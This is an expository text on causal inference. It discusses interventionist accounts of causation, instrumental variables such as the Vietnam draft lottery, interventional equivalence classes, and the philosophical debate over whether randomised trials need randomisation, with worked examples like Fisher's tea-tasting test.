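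Strandin nevertheless concludes that the circularity is vicious if the account is supposed to define causation, because the conditions become too weak to determine what causation is. The account still provides a sufficient condition, which Strandin regards as part of a good theory of intervention: if Y changes under a genuine intervention on X, then X causes Y. Reading the account this way seems safer, and an experimenter needs only the sufficient condition.

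Price now prefers to ask how creatures like us came to use the concept of causation instead of trying to define it. Those creatures would have had to be agents, but would not have needed a concept of agency. Price finds support in Woodward's suggestion that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, and are right often enough for the habit to be useful. When someone flips an unfamiliar wall switch and a light comes on, their reason for flipping it is usually unconnected with anything else that controls the light. But a doctor in a badly run trial may unconsciously give a drug to the healthier patients, and the habit then leads to the wrong conclusion.

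### How anyone knows that something is an intervention

The circularity causes more trouble when an investigator needs evidence that I meets the conditions. Baumgartner and Drouet ask how an investigator could show this using only Woodward's account of causation. Condition 1 requires that I cause X, which on Woodward's account means that some intervention on I would change X. That requires another variable, I₂, that is an intervention variable for I. I₂ must then cause I, which requires a variable I₃, and so on without end. Checking the other conditions starts further regresses.

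Baumgartner and Drouet agree that a coin toss is an intervention on who gets a drug, but say that we know this from a source other than Woodward's definition. That source could be a theory that identifies causes by probability and time order. The coin toss comes before the treatment and is correlated with it, no third variable explains the correlation, and the result of the toss does not help predict recovery once we know who was treated.

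Hardly anyone would dispute this background knowledge about coins, but in other cases the whole dispute is about it. In the nineteenth century Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet disagreed about whether life could arise from non-living matter. Experimenters heated the air, filtered it through cotton or passed it through sulphuric acid to find out whether anything would still grow once the air contained no living things. If nothing grew, a believer in spontaneous generation could object that the treatment had also destroyed some lifeless ingredient from which life arises. In Woodward's terms, the objection is that heating the air broke condition 3, because it affected growth by a route other than killing germs.

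Manipulating one variable often affects the outcome through other routes as well. Suppose researchers give patients an antidepressant to find out whether depression causes insomnia. If the drug makes people sleepy, their sleep could improve even if depression has no effect on sleep, so someone has to study the drug's side effects first.

Baumgartner and Drouet prove that, under the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, patterns of independence can sometimes establish that I is an intervention variable, but that the intervention is then unnecessary. For example, if the records show that I affects X and has no connection with Y except through X, then dependence between I and Y means that X causes Y, and independence means that it does not. The records therefore already show whether X causes Y. An investigator needs weaker assumptions to be able to identify the intervention variable and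 still learn something by using it.

This means that ordinary records can contain something as good as an experiment. It doesn't undermine ordinary experiments, where the coin comes from outside the variables under study and the experimenter has other grounds for trusting it.

### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

Woodward's four conditions do not mention people. An intervention does not require a free human choice, and the barometer example shows that such a choice is not enough. Any process with the right causal features counts as an intervention, which is why natural experiments can work. For example, a child randomly inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene.

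Lotteries are the clearest examples of interventions in social life. From 1969, the US government drew birth dates at random to set the order in which it would draft men for the Vietnam War. The economist Joshua Angrist used this lottery in 1990 to study how military service affected men's later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men would have been misleading, because men who expected to earn little as civilians may have been more likely to volunteer.

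The lottery did not completely control who served. Some men volunteered although they had drawn safe numbers, and others drew unsafe numbers but never served. It therefore breaks condition 2, but it can still reveal the size of an effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 35% of men with unsafe numbers served, compared with 20% of men with safe ones, and that the men with unsafe numbers later earned $300 a year less on average. If the lottery affected earnings only through service, then the extra 15 men in every 100 who served must account for the whole difference:

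effect of service = −$300 ÷ (0.35 − 0.20) = −$2,000 a year

This is an average for the men who served because of the number they drew, and it assumes that nobody served *because* they had drawn a safe number. Economists call the lottery number an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects X and is connected with Y only through X. Scheines has observed that when observational data support the conclusion that X causes Y, it is often because they contain a detectable variable of this kind.

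The random draw guarantees condition 4 on average, but not condition 3. If men with unsafe numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, and the extra education raised their earnings, the lottery affected earnings by a second route and the calculation is wrong. Deliberate randomisation has the same weakness. Papineau notes that patients might feel anxious about being assigned a drug at random, and this anxiety might disrupt a mechanism that works normally in everyone else.

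### Causes beyond anyone's reach

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price raised this example against their own theory. They answered that seismologists can manipulate models of plates, and that the real plates resemble the models in intrinsic features, which Menzies and Price took to be non-causal. Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size. A model resembles an earthquake in the relevant way only if the same causes are at work in both, so the resemblance is causal.

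Price replies that Woodward also has to extrapolate, for example to the inside of the sun, and that an agency theorist can use whatever principles Woodward uses. This reply is fair, but it most helps agency theorists who, like Price, have stopped trying to define causation in non-causal terms.

Price also denies that an agency theory makes causes depend on the existence of people. Sunsets were red before anyone existed to see them, even if our concept of red comes from how things look to us.

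The moon and the tides are a harder case for Woodward. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but moving the moon would take another massive object, whose gravity would also pull on the oceans. This breaks condition 3, and perhaps every physically possible way of moving the moon would break it too. Woodward argues that this does not matter as long as an established theory determines what would happen if the moon alone moved. Newton's theory does, because it implies that the force that raises tides falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the moon's distance would cut that force to about an eighth. The difficulty does not arise on Pearl's definition, because a modeller can set the variable to a new value without explaining how it got there.

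Woodward's claim is about what would happen under an intervention, and observation can support such a claim even if nobody could carry the intervention out. This counts against Cartwright's complaint that accounts like Woodward's rule out the word "cause" wherever one favoured test is unavailable.

Pearl himself sees a limit when the model includes the whole universe, because nothing outside it can intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, arguing that one can still imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of physics to work out what would follow.

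### Race, sex and other attributes

We can easily picture the moon somewhere else, but it is much harder to say what it would mean to change only a person's race and what follows from it. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued in 1986 that causal claims about things nobody could manipulate even in principle are defective or have no clear meaning. Race and sex are among the usual examples of such things.

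Others find it obvious that being a raven can cause a bird to be black. Pearl's definition allows this, because a modeller can write an equation with a variable for species and change that variable's value. Woodward's version requires a coherent idea of the change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that turning a kitten into a lizard is a coherent idea.

A claim can also be unclear because there are too many possible manipulations. One example is the claim that obesity shortens life, since losing weight through exercise would affect lifespan very differently from losing it by taking up smoking.

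One solution is to replace the attribute with something that can change. A biologist can ask which genes make ravens black, and what would happen if someone altered them. Researchers who study hiring have sent employers otherwise identical job applications under names associated with different racial groups. This intervenes on what the employer believes about the applicant's race, and it can reveal discrimination when employers review applications. It cannot reveal how race affected real applicants' schooling or work experience, because those are the same in every application.

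Sex also combines several things that could vary separately, including hormones, upbringing and other people's expectations. A claim that sex affects pay could be about any of them, but an experiment that varies the names on job applications tests only employers' expectations.

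## Why setting a variable reveals its effects

Doctors prescribe a drug for many reasons, and some of those reasons also affect whether the patient recovers. A researcher who assigns the drug by coin toss stops all those reasons from influencing who gets it, without having to identify them. Eberhardt and Scheines call this a structural intervention because it changes the causal structure while it lasts.

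Their definition adds a policy variable, I, to the causal graph, much as Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's does. I is a structural intervention on a variable X if it meets these conditions:

- I is either on or off. It represents the decision to run an experiment, so it doesn't need a probability of its own.
- While I is off, every variable behaves as it would if nobody interfered.
- I directly causes X and nothing else in the system.
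- Nothing causes I.
- While I is on, X does not depend on its usual causes. I alone determines how probable each value of X is, and every other variable responds to its direct causes as before.

Switching I on erases every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows in place. In the product of probabilities, it replaces one factor and keeps the rest. For age (A), treatment (T) and health outcome (H), the two products are

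I off: P(A, T, H) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(H | A, T)

I on: P(A, T, H) = P(A) × P(T | I = on) × P(H | A, T)

If a researcher tosses a fair coin to assign each patient a drug or a placebo, the probability of each treatment under the intervention, P(T | I = on), is one half regardless of the patient's age. The coin toss determines who gets the drug but doesn't change how the drug works. Pearl's do(T = t) is the special case in which the intervention gives one treatment probability 1.

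### Testing the three models

Three mechanisms could produce the 80% table equally well: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden variable L causes both. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1.

- If X causes Y, the product is P(X) × P(Y | X). The experiment replaces P(X) and keeps P(Y | X), so Y is 1 with probability 80%.
- If Y causes X, the product is P(Y) × P(X | Y). The experiment replaces P(X | Y), but a fair coin still decides Y, so Y is 1 with probability 50%.
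- If L causes both, X no longer copies L, but Y still matches L 80% of the time. L is 1 half the time, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%.

Setting Y to 1 and looking at X gives the mirror image of these results:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | L causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1) on seeing X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1) on setting X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(X = 1) on setting Y = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

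The two experiments together identify the right model, which no amount of watching could do. (This assumes that the experimenter keeps every record, because selection can produce the 80% table in an experiment too.)

The three models give the same value for every probability an observer can measure, but they differ in which of those probabilities describe mechanisms. For example, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 80% in all three. That figure describes how Y responds to X only if X causes Y. Otherwise it results from the way X normally gets its value, and it no longer holds when X gets its value in some other way.

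Setting X and finding no change in Y rules out only the model where X causes Y. An experimenter who already knows that the two variables have no common cause can then conclude that Y causes X. Otherwise, the experimenter has to set Y as well.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, start from the same three structures and ask how many samples it takes to distinguish them. This requires testing whether the values of Y under the experiment come from a different distribution than usual. The test is easy in this example because 100 trials would give about 80 ones if X causes Y and about 50 if it does not. For continuous variables, no finite sample is enough to compare two arbitrary distributions, so Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the distributions are smooth.

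### A cause and a confounder together

Often X affects Y and a confounder L affects both. Suppose a fair coin decides L, and X copies L. Y copies X with probability 30%, copies L with probability 30%, and otherwise follows a separate coin toss. X and Y then agree 60% of the time through copying and another 20% by chance, so this fourth mechanism also produces the 80% table.

If an experimenter sets X to 1, L is still equally likely to be 0 or 1:

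P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

By the same arithmetic, Y equals 1 in 35% of cases when X is set to 0. In observational data, Y equals 1 in 80% of cases where X is 1 and 20% of cases where X is 0, a gap of 60 points. Setting X produces a gap of 30 points, so half of the association comes from X's effect on Y. Setting Y leaves X equal to 1 in 50% of cases, which suggests that Y does not cause X and that the other half comes from a confounder.

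Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, use this comparison, which they call a do-see test, to locate hidden confounders. Testing for independence would not work when X also causes Y. Isolating the confounder's contribution would require cutting the arrow from X to Y by setting Y, which would also cut the confounder's arrow into Y.

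With more variables, observing X and setting X can give different results even without a hidden common cause. In the drug example, they differ because of age, a measured confounder. Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore have the experimenter set all the measured direct causes of X and Y, both when observing X and when setting it. Any remaining difference shows that X and Y have a hidden common cause. If no difference remains, they do not have one, except in special cases where the numbers happen to match.

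### The argument, premise by premise

In *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, Cartwright (2007) describes the ideal randomised trial as a deductive method in which a positive result implies the causal conclusion if the trial's assumptions are true. Cartwright (2011) calls such a trial a "clincher", in contrast to methods that merely "vouch for" their conclusions.

1. The setting, meaning whatever decides the value of X, is independent of everything upstream of X and Y.
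2. The setting alone determines X.
3. The setting can affect Y only through X.
4. If two variables are dependent, one causes the other or something causes both.
5. Y turns out to depend on the setting.

Therefore X causes Y.

The dependence between the setting and Y has three possible explanations: Y affects the setting, something else affects both, or the setting affects Y. Experimenters make the setting independent of everything upstream, usually by randomising it, and this rules out the first two. So the setting affects Y, and since it can do so only through X, X must affect Y.

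The premise that the setting alone determines X, which this reasoning did not use, lets an experimenter compare cases by the value of X itself. The Vietnam draft lottery only partly determined who served, so Angrist had to compare men by their lottery numbers instead. When the setting fully determines X, comparing cases by setting is the same as comparing them by X, and the difference in Y is the size of X's effect.

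The fourth premise follows from the causal Markov condition. Cartwright treats it as a general metaphysical premise, which the design of an experiment does not establish. The design is meant to ensure that all other factors relevant to the outcome have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups.

Kocaoglu and colleagues prove a version of this result for graphs with any number of variables, including hidden ones. After an experimenter sets X, no arrows lead into X, so any route from X to Y must start with an arrow out of X. The next arrow either continues in the same direction or points back and creates a collider. A collider blocks dependence unless someone holds it or one of its effects fixed. So a route that carries dependence must follow the arrows all the way from X to Y, which makes X a cause of Y. No hidden confounder can be on such a route, because in their graphs nothing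 causes the hidden variables.

The proof requires comparing everyone in the experiment. If both a drug and poor general health cause nausea, then among patients with nausea, those who did not get the drug are probably in worse health. Comparing only patients with nausea would make the drug look better than it is, even though a coin flip determined who got it.

Setting X shows its total effect on Y, by all routes together, so a change in Y does not show whether X is a direct cause. To test whether X directly causes Y, an experimenter can set every variable except Y, changing X while holding the others fixed so that none of them can pass on X's influence.

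### When nothing changes

If an experimenter sets X to various values and Y stays the same, the premises above are not enough to rule out X as a cause of Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal Markov condition can never imply that two variables are dependent. Ruling out X also requires faithfulness, this time applied to the graph that remains after the experimenter has erased the arrows into X.

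In the earlier example, where X's effect on Z through Y cancelled its direct effect, setting X alone does not change Z. But if the experimenter also holds Y fixed, raising X lowers Z. Similarly, cutting the power to a machine with a back-up generator has no visible effect until someone disconnects the generator.

Effects can also cancel across people. A drug that saves one patient in ten and kills another one in ten leaves the survival rate unchanged. A trial that finds no difference in survival therefore shows only that the drug does not change the overall rate, not that it has no effect on anyone.

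Intervening does prevent one kind of cancellation, in which a confounder offsets an effect. In the earlier example, treatment and recovery looked unrelated because the patients whom the treatment would help never received it. Assigning treatment by coin toss would give it to some of them, and their recoveries would make the recovery rate higher in the treated group than in the untreated group.

### Knowing the manipulation instead of the system

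According to Scheines in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, students have heard that only experiments can establish causation for nearly as long as statisticians have used the word "correlation". The argument above supports a weaker claim, because experiments also depend on assumptions.

To infer from records that a drug works, a researcher has to know what else affects both treatment and recovery, and there may be many possible factors that nobody has measured. If the researcher assigns the drug by coin toss, they instead need to know that the toss meets Woodward's conditions, which experimenters can often ensure by design.

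The experimenter still has to make assumptions about the system, such as that dependence always has a causal explanation and that the other mechanisms carry on as before during the experiment. It can also be hard to know what the manipulation did, as Pasteur and Pouchet's dispute over heated air showed. Cartwright (2007) argues that other methods are deductive in the same way as the ideal trial and so have an equal claim to be the gold standard. That seems right as a point about logic, but in practice it is usually easier to find out whether someone tossed a coin honestly than whether anyone has overlooked a common cause.

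### What setting a variable hides

Eberhardt and colleagues state that randomising a variable provides information about its effects but hides its causes. The causes are hidden because randomising cuts the variable off from them.

Suppose that fire in a building causes smoke, and that both the smoke and the fire's heat set off an alarm. To learn how the three are related, an investigator first tosses a coin each day to decide whether the alarm rings, using its test button to sound it and a switch to silence it. Fire and smoke still occur together, but the alarm is now independent of both. The results would be the same if the alarm were broken and could not detect smoke or heat.

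Eberhardt and Scheines use a graph with this structure to show that experiments, like observations, have equivalence classes. Assuming the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, an investigator who sets only the alarm can conclude that it causes neither fire nor smoke and that an arrow joins fire and smoke. The experiment doesn't show which way that arrow points, whether fire directly affects the alarm, or whether smoke does, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs remain possible. Setting only the alarm therefore leaves more possibilities open than observation alone, which would have left six because the true graph has an arrow between every pair of variables.

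To learn what the first experiment could not show, an investigator can light small fires on days chosen by coin toss. Smoke and the alarm both depend on these fires, so fire causes both. The alarm experiment showed that the alarm does not cause smoke, so smoke must cause the alarm.

Setting several variables at once hides more of the causal structure than setting one, because each target gets its value from its own coin toss, which removes any arrow between two targets. For example, an investigator who sets both the fire and the alarm in the same experiment learns nothing about whether fire affects the alarm.

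### Interventional equivalence classes

An interventional equivalence class is a set of causal graphs that a given collection of experiments cannot tell apart. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, make this precise by treating the outcome as a list of probability distributions, one per experiment, and counting passive observation as an experiment that sets no variables. Two graphs are equivalent if they can produce exactly the same lists.

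They also prove a criterion for checking equivalence from the graphs. It applies if each variable is left alone in at least one experiment, which is always true when the collection includes observation without intervention. Two graphs are then equivalent if and only if they meet two conditions. First, they must pass Verma and Pearl's test for Markov equivalence, which requires the same joined pairs and the same unshielded colliders. Second, for every experiment, the two graphs must still have arrows between the same pairs after all arrows into the variables set by that experiment are erased.

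Suppose the investigator has watched the building and also set the alarm. A graph that matches the true one except that smoke causes fire passes the test. Both graphs join all three pairs of variables, neither has an unshielded collider, and erasing the arrows into the alarm leaves only the link between fire and smoke in each. A graph in which the alarm causes smoke fails the test, because the erasure leaves the link between the alarm and smoke in that graph but removes it from the true one.

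Applying the definition to other combinations of experiments gives these numbers:

| What the investigator does | Graphs still possible |
|---|---|
| Watches | 6 |
| Sets the alarm | 8 |
| Watches, and sets the alarm | 2 |
| Sets the fire | 2 |
| Sets the alarm in one experiment and the fire in another | 1 |

An experiment that sets the alarm leaves eight possible graphs by itself, but only two when combined with observation. Observation shows that the alarm normally depends on both fire and smoke, whatever else stays fixed, so an arrow must join it to each. Those dependences disappear when the experiment sets the alarm, so both arrows must point into the alarm. In general, if the collection meets Hauser and Bühlmann's requirement, an experiment that sets exactly one end of an arrow reveals its direction, because the link survives if the experiment sets the cause and disappears if it sets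 the effect.

If a variable is set in every experiment, it may be impossible to tell which variables are connected. In Hauser and Bühlmann's simplest case, which has two variables, an investigator who only ever sets X cannot distinguish a system where Y causes X from one where the two are unrelated. Adding observational records or a separate experiment that sets Y solves this.

How much an experiment reveals also depends on which variable it sets. Hauser and Bühlmann consider variables in a row, each linked only to its neighbours, with no colliders. Nine such variables have nine possible graphs, because influence can start at any one of them and spread outwards. Suppose an investigator who has already observed the system sets the middle variable. If both neighbours respond, influence starts in the middle and the whole graph is known. If only one neighbour responds, influence starts on the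 other side, which leaves four possible graphs. Setting a variable at the end of the row might also identify the whole graph, but it is more likely to leave eight possible graphs.

### Equivalence with hidden confounders

Hauser and Bühlmann assume causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no hidden common causes. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, extend the idea to graphs that have them. Their criterion uses both the independences within each experiment and comparisons between experiments, such as the do-see test. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) also allows for selection after treatment.

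When there are hidden confounders, erasing arrows can reveal structure as well as hide it. Zhou and colleagues give an abstract example that fits a clinic sending reminder letters to some patients. The letters make people more likely to take a drug, and the drug helps them recover. Careful people are also more likely both to take the drug and to recover, but the clinic doesn't measure carefulness. The clinic wants to know whether the letters also help in some other way, perhaps by encouraging people to rest.

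Testing for independence in the clinic's records can't settle whether the letters affect recovery other than through the drug. Letters and recovery are dependent overall because of the drug. They are still dependent among patients who took the drug, because those who took it without a letter tend to be more careful, and carefulness also affects recovery. Taking the drug is a collider between the letters and carefulness, so this dependence appears whether or not the letters affect recovery in another way.

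If the clinic decides by coin toss who takes the drug, neither letters nor carefulness can influence who does. Assuming faithfulness, patients who got letters will recover at a different rate from the rest only if the letters affect recovery by some route other than the drug. Zhou and colleagues show that a soft intervention on drug-taking could not distinguish the two possibilities, because letters and carefulness would still influence who takes the drug.

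## What randomisation adds

Instead of tossing a coin, the clinic could have had a manager list who was to take the drug. That would have stopped careful patients from choosing it themselves. But if the manager had picked the patients who looked most reliable, carefulness would still have affected who took it.

A coin toss avoids this problem because it is independent of the patients' other characteristics, known or not. It also has known probabilities, so an experimenter can calculate how often a useless treatment would appear to work. In 1884, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow used chance to avoid bias in a psychology experiment that tested how small a difference in weight people could feel. This was probably the first randomised experiment, according to *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization* (Zhao, 2022). Ronald Fisher worked out how to use the known probabilities and explained the method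 in *The Design of Experiments* (1935).

### Fisher's eight cups of tea

One chapter of that book, which also appeared as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), concerns a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. An experimenter makes eight cups, four each way, and serves them in random order. She knows that there are four of each kind and has to sort them. The number of ways to pick four cups out of eight is

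(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

so if she can't taste any difference, she has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting every cup correctly. Getting three of each kind right would be much less impressive. Sixteen of the 70 choices are that good and one is better, so a guesser would do at least that well 24% of the time.

These figures need some justification, because the cups will differ in other ways. Some will be hotter, thicker or stronger than others, and Fisher thought it impossible to list all such differences, let alone remove them. These differences could easily spoil the test. Suppose someone put sugar in all the milk-first cups and none of the others. A woman who could taste only the sugar would sort the cups into the right two groups and then have to guess which was which. She would succeed half the time instead of once in 70.

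Randomising solves this problem without making the cups alike. Suppose the heat, thickness and strength of each cup already determine which four cups she will call milk-first. The experimenter then draws four cups at random to receive the milk first. Whichever four she will name, the draw has exactly a 1 in 70 chance of matching them. Fisher made the same point about crop experiments in a letter that the statistician Stephen Senn quotes in *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (2012): "Let the Devil choose the yields of the plots to his liking". The test is still valid if the experimenter then assigns the treatments at random.

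### A randomisation test on eight patients

The same reasoning works for measurements. Suppose eight people with insomnia join a trial of a sleeping pill. The experimenter shuffles eight cards to choose four people for the pill, and the others get a dummy pill. Over the next two weeks, they sleep well on this many nights:

| | Nights of good sleep | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 9, 8, 7, 5 | 7.25 |
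| Dummy pill | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 3.75 |

If the pill did nothing for anyone, each person would have had the same number of good nights in either group, and the shuffle only determined which four numbers went in the top row. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose those four. Only two average 7.25 or more: the actual one, and 9, 8, 7 and 6. The shuffle alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the pill with probability 2/70, or about 3%. Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and by convention they often call a result significant if it is below 5%.

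The calculation assumes nothing about what makes people sleep well, because the eight numbers already include any effects of age, noise and coffee. It also doesn't require the numbers to follow a bell curve, or the eight people to be typical of anyone else. But if a doctor had picked the four people for the pill, we would have no reason to treat the 70 choices as equally likely, so the 3% would be meaningless.

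A low p-value means that either the pill affected somebody's sleep or the shuffle produced an unusual split. Fisher did not think that one experiment could rule out an unusual split, however significant the result. He thought that researchers had demonstrated an effect only when they knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result.

### Independence is not balance

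Randomising makes treatment independent of how sick patients are, so sicker patients are no more likely than others to get the drug. This independence is a property of the procedure and doesn't guarantee balance, because the groups produced by a single randomisation may still differ by chance. People often confuse independence with balance when they say that randomising makes the two groups alike.

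Randomisation can make treatment independent of how ill patients are while leaving the groups badly unbalanced. Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, quotes a thought experiment by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland that shows this. Two people arrive at a hospital after heart attacks. One is certain to die and the other is certain to survive, whether or not they get the drug lidocaine. A coin toss determines which of them gets it, so the drug will seem either to kill or to save, depending on the toss. Every trial gives the wrong answer, although the errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

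Randomisation balances groups better in larger trials. Suppose 10 of 20 patients carry a risk factor, and an experimenter randomly splits the 20 into two groups of 10. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 34% divide the carriers evenly, 48% divide them 6–4, and 18% put seven or more in one group.

A 7–3 split of carriers could matter a great deal. If 20% of carriers and 80% of other patients recover, we should expect about four recoveries in the group with seven carriers and six in the other, even if the drug has no effect.

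With 2,000 patients, half of them carriers, a random split into two groups of 1,000 practically never puts 700 carriers in one group. The number of carriers in each group typically differs from 500 by about 11, and a difference of 200 would be almost 18 times as large. About 95% of splits put between 478 and 522 carriers in each group. Even at the edge of that range, the risk factor would produce a difference in recovery rates of less than three percentage points.

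### The case against randomising

The philosophers Peter Urbach and John Worrall disputed a claim often made by advocates of randomised trials, that randomising controls for every confounder, known and unknown. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), Worrall granted that any one factor is unlikely to be badly unbalanced, but argued that because there may be indefinitely many factors, the chance that at least one is unbalanced could be high.

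In *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, Fuller (2018) considers an outcome with 14 independent causes, each with a 95% chance of being acceptably balanced. The chance that all 14 are acceptably balanced is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. Fourteen is probably too few, since dozens of genes can contribute to a single outcome. A larger trial would make the imbalances smaller but would not raise the 49%, because Fuller counts a split as acceptable if it is among the 95% most even that randomising produces in a trial of that size.

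Papineau defended randomising in 1994 by arguing that it makes all other causes independent of the treatment, which would show up in the frequencies if researchers repeated the trial many times. Worrall replied that researchers run a real trial once, and nothing guarantees that its groups resemble the long-run average. He is right, and Greenland's two patients are an extreme example, but his reply does not refute Papineau's claim about independence.

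Urbach and Worrall also thought experimenters could do as well without randomising, by matching the groups on every factor they had reason to think important and then dividing the patients in any way that gave no cause for suspicion. Urbach suggested going by the order in which patients arrived or the side on which they parted their hair. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* takes a similar view, using simple mathematical models to question Fisher's claim that randomising frees experimenters from worrying about innumerable disturbing causes.

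### Why every cause need not be balanced

Senn replies in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2012) that a valid trial does not need balanced groups, because the analysis already allows for imbalance. Suppose that, among the 20 patients, the group taking a useless drug has by bad luck only three carriers, and six of its members recover compared with four in the other group. An experimenter unaware of the risk factor can still run a randomisation test. Ten of the 20 patients recovered, and 33% of random splits would put six or more of those ten in the drug group, so the experimenter has no reason to conclude that the drug works.

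A hidden cause that makes the groups differ will usually also make patients differ within each group. The analysis uses the differences within groups to judge how large a difference between groups chance could produce. To undermine the result, Worrall's hidden causes would have to affect the difference between groups much more than the differences within them, and randomising makes that improbable. According to Matthews (2026), Donald Mainland made a similar point in a 1952 medical statistics textbook, advising that treatments be allocated by chance so that researchers could "tell what allowance to make for the inequalities".

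Senn illustrates the size of the allowance with a trial of a drug for bed-wetting. Each of 29 patients spent 14 days on the drug and 14 days on a placebo, and had on average 2.17 more dry nights on the drug. Comparing each patient with themselves removes lasting differences between people, such as their genes. Senn then reanalysed the same figures as if they came from separate groups of patients, who might have differed in all those ways:

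| Analysis | Extra dry nights | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient compared with themselves | 2.17 | 0.91 to 3.43 | 0.0007 |
| Treated as separate groups | 2.17 | 0.24 to 4.10 | 0.014 |

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. The second analysis is wrong for this trial because it is meant for trials that randomise people to separate groups. Its interval is wider because it allows for unmeasured differences between people.

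Infinitely many causes would not change this. In *Indefinite irrelevance* (2013), Senn compares their combined influence to the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 1 however many terms it has. For example, a common measure of lung function in asthma trials ranges from about 500 to 5,000 millilitres. Even if 30,000 genes affected it, their joint effect could not take a patient outside that range.

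Maziarz similarly argues that randomising balances the sum of all other influences "in the statistical sense", meaning that large differences in the sum between groups are unlikely and researchers can calculate how unlikely. This seems right, but Maziarz also says that confounders average out more as their number grows, which is not true in general. If 100 independent influences each typically move a patient's score by one point, together they typically move it by ten. Researchers can still draw the inference because this variation also appears within the groups, where they can measure it.

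Fuller uses a thought experiment to show that balancing each cause separately is the wrong goal. A protein appears in the blood only of people who have both a raw material and an enzyme that converts it. In each of two groups, half the people have the raw material and half have the enzyme, so both causes are balanced. But in one group the people with the raw material also have the enzyme, while in the other nobody has both. Half of the first group therefore have the protein and none of the second group do, even if the treatment has no effect. The joint contribution of the other causes has to be similar across the groups. It doesn't have to be identical, as long as it differs less between the groups than the outcome does.

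### Causes that the experimenter can see

An experimenter who knows about an imbalance should not rely on chance to allow for it. Senn explains why with two dice, one red and one black. The probability that they add up to 10 is 1/12, and it is still 1/12 if someone rolls the red die first and hides it. But if the red die is visible, the probability is 0 when it shows 3 or less and 1/6 when it shows 4 or more. A trial's usual calculations average over hidden causes, just as the 1/12 averages over the hidden die. If the experimenter can see that one group has seven carriers, the analysis should compare carriers with carriers and non-carriers with non-carriers.

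It is often better to balance known causes before the trial. The experimenter can randomly split the ten carriers into two groups of five, then do the same with the other ten patients. This guarantees that each treatment group gets five carriers and still leaves 252 × 252 = 63,504 possible allocations. An experimenter can therefore use matching and randomisation together, and Senn sums up Fisher's advice as "balance what you can and randomise what you can't".

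Matching on many factors at once is rarely possible in medicine, because patients join a trial as they fall ill, and some finish before others start. But if the analysis adjusts for a factor, failing to balance it perfectly reduces precision, on average, only about as much as losing one patient from the trial.

### Is an unsuspicious rule as good as a coin?

Once experimenters have matched the groups on everything they can, they still have to decide who gets the treatment. Urbach thought any rule was acceptable if nobody had a reason to distrust it.

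People may trust an assignment rule only because they know little about it. An American researcher might assign people in India to a job-training programme by the letters in their surnames, unaware that surnames there can indicate caste. Experts make such mistakes too. In 1991 Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth to study how schooling affects wages, assuming it was unrelated to other influences on wages. Two decades later, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that season of birth is related to some of those influences. Assigning people with a properly shuffled pack of cards avoids this problem, because the order of the cards doesn't depend on anything about the people.

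People are also bad at imitating chance. Fisher imagined testing for telepathy by thinking of the queen of diamonds and asking thousands of radio listeners to guess the card. More than one in 52 would get it right, because people choose red cards more often than black ones. If the experimenter picked the card on a whim, such habits would be a common cause of the choice and the guesses.

Austin Bradford Hill, who helped bring randomised trials into medicine, at first recommended giving the treatment to every other patient, and near the end of his life he still suspected that strict alternation would be random. Matthews (2026) calls this a fallacy, since alternation is only as random as the order in which patients arrive. Alternation is also predictable, so a doctor who knows the next patient will get the drug can hold back someone who looks too ill. A random list has the same weakness if doctors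 can see it. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials part 1* reports that Hill insisted on concealing the list for this reason.

The best argument against randomising comes from decision theory. A random allocation is drawn from all the possible ones, so its expected error is the average of their expected errors. The economist Maximilian Kasy points out that the best allocation's expected error can be no larger than that average. An experimenter who is sure which factors matter should therefore find and use the best allocation.

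Martinez and Teira answer in *Why Experimental Balance is Still a Reason to Randomize* by citing the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues. The best allocation depends on what the experimenter already believes, but an experiment usually has to persuade people with different beliefs. For any fixed allocation, some sceptic can suspect a factor it leaves unbalanced. Banerjee and colleagues prove that an experimenter who cares enough about persuading such sceptics should randomise, and that doing so reduces precision only slightly.

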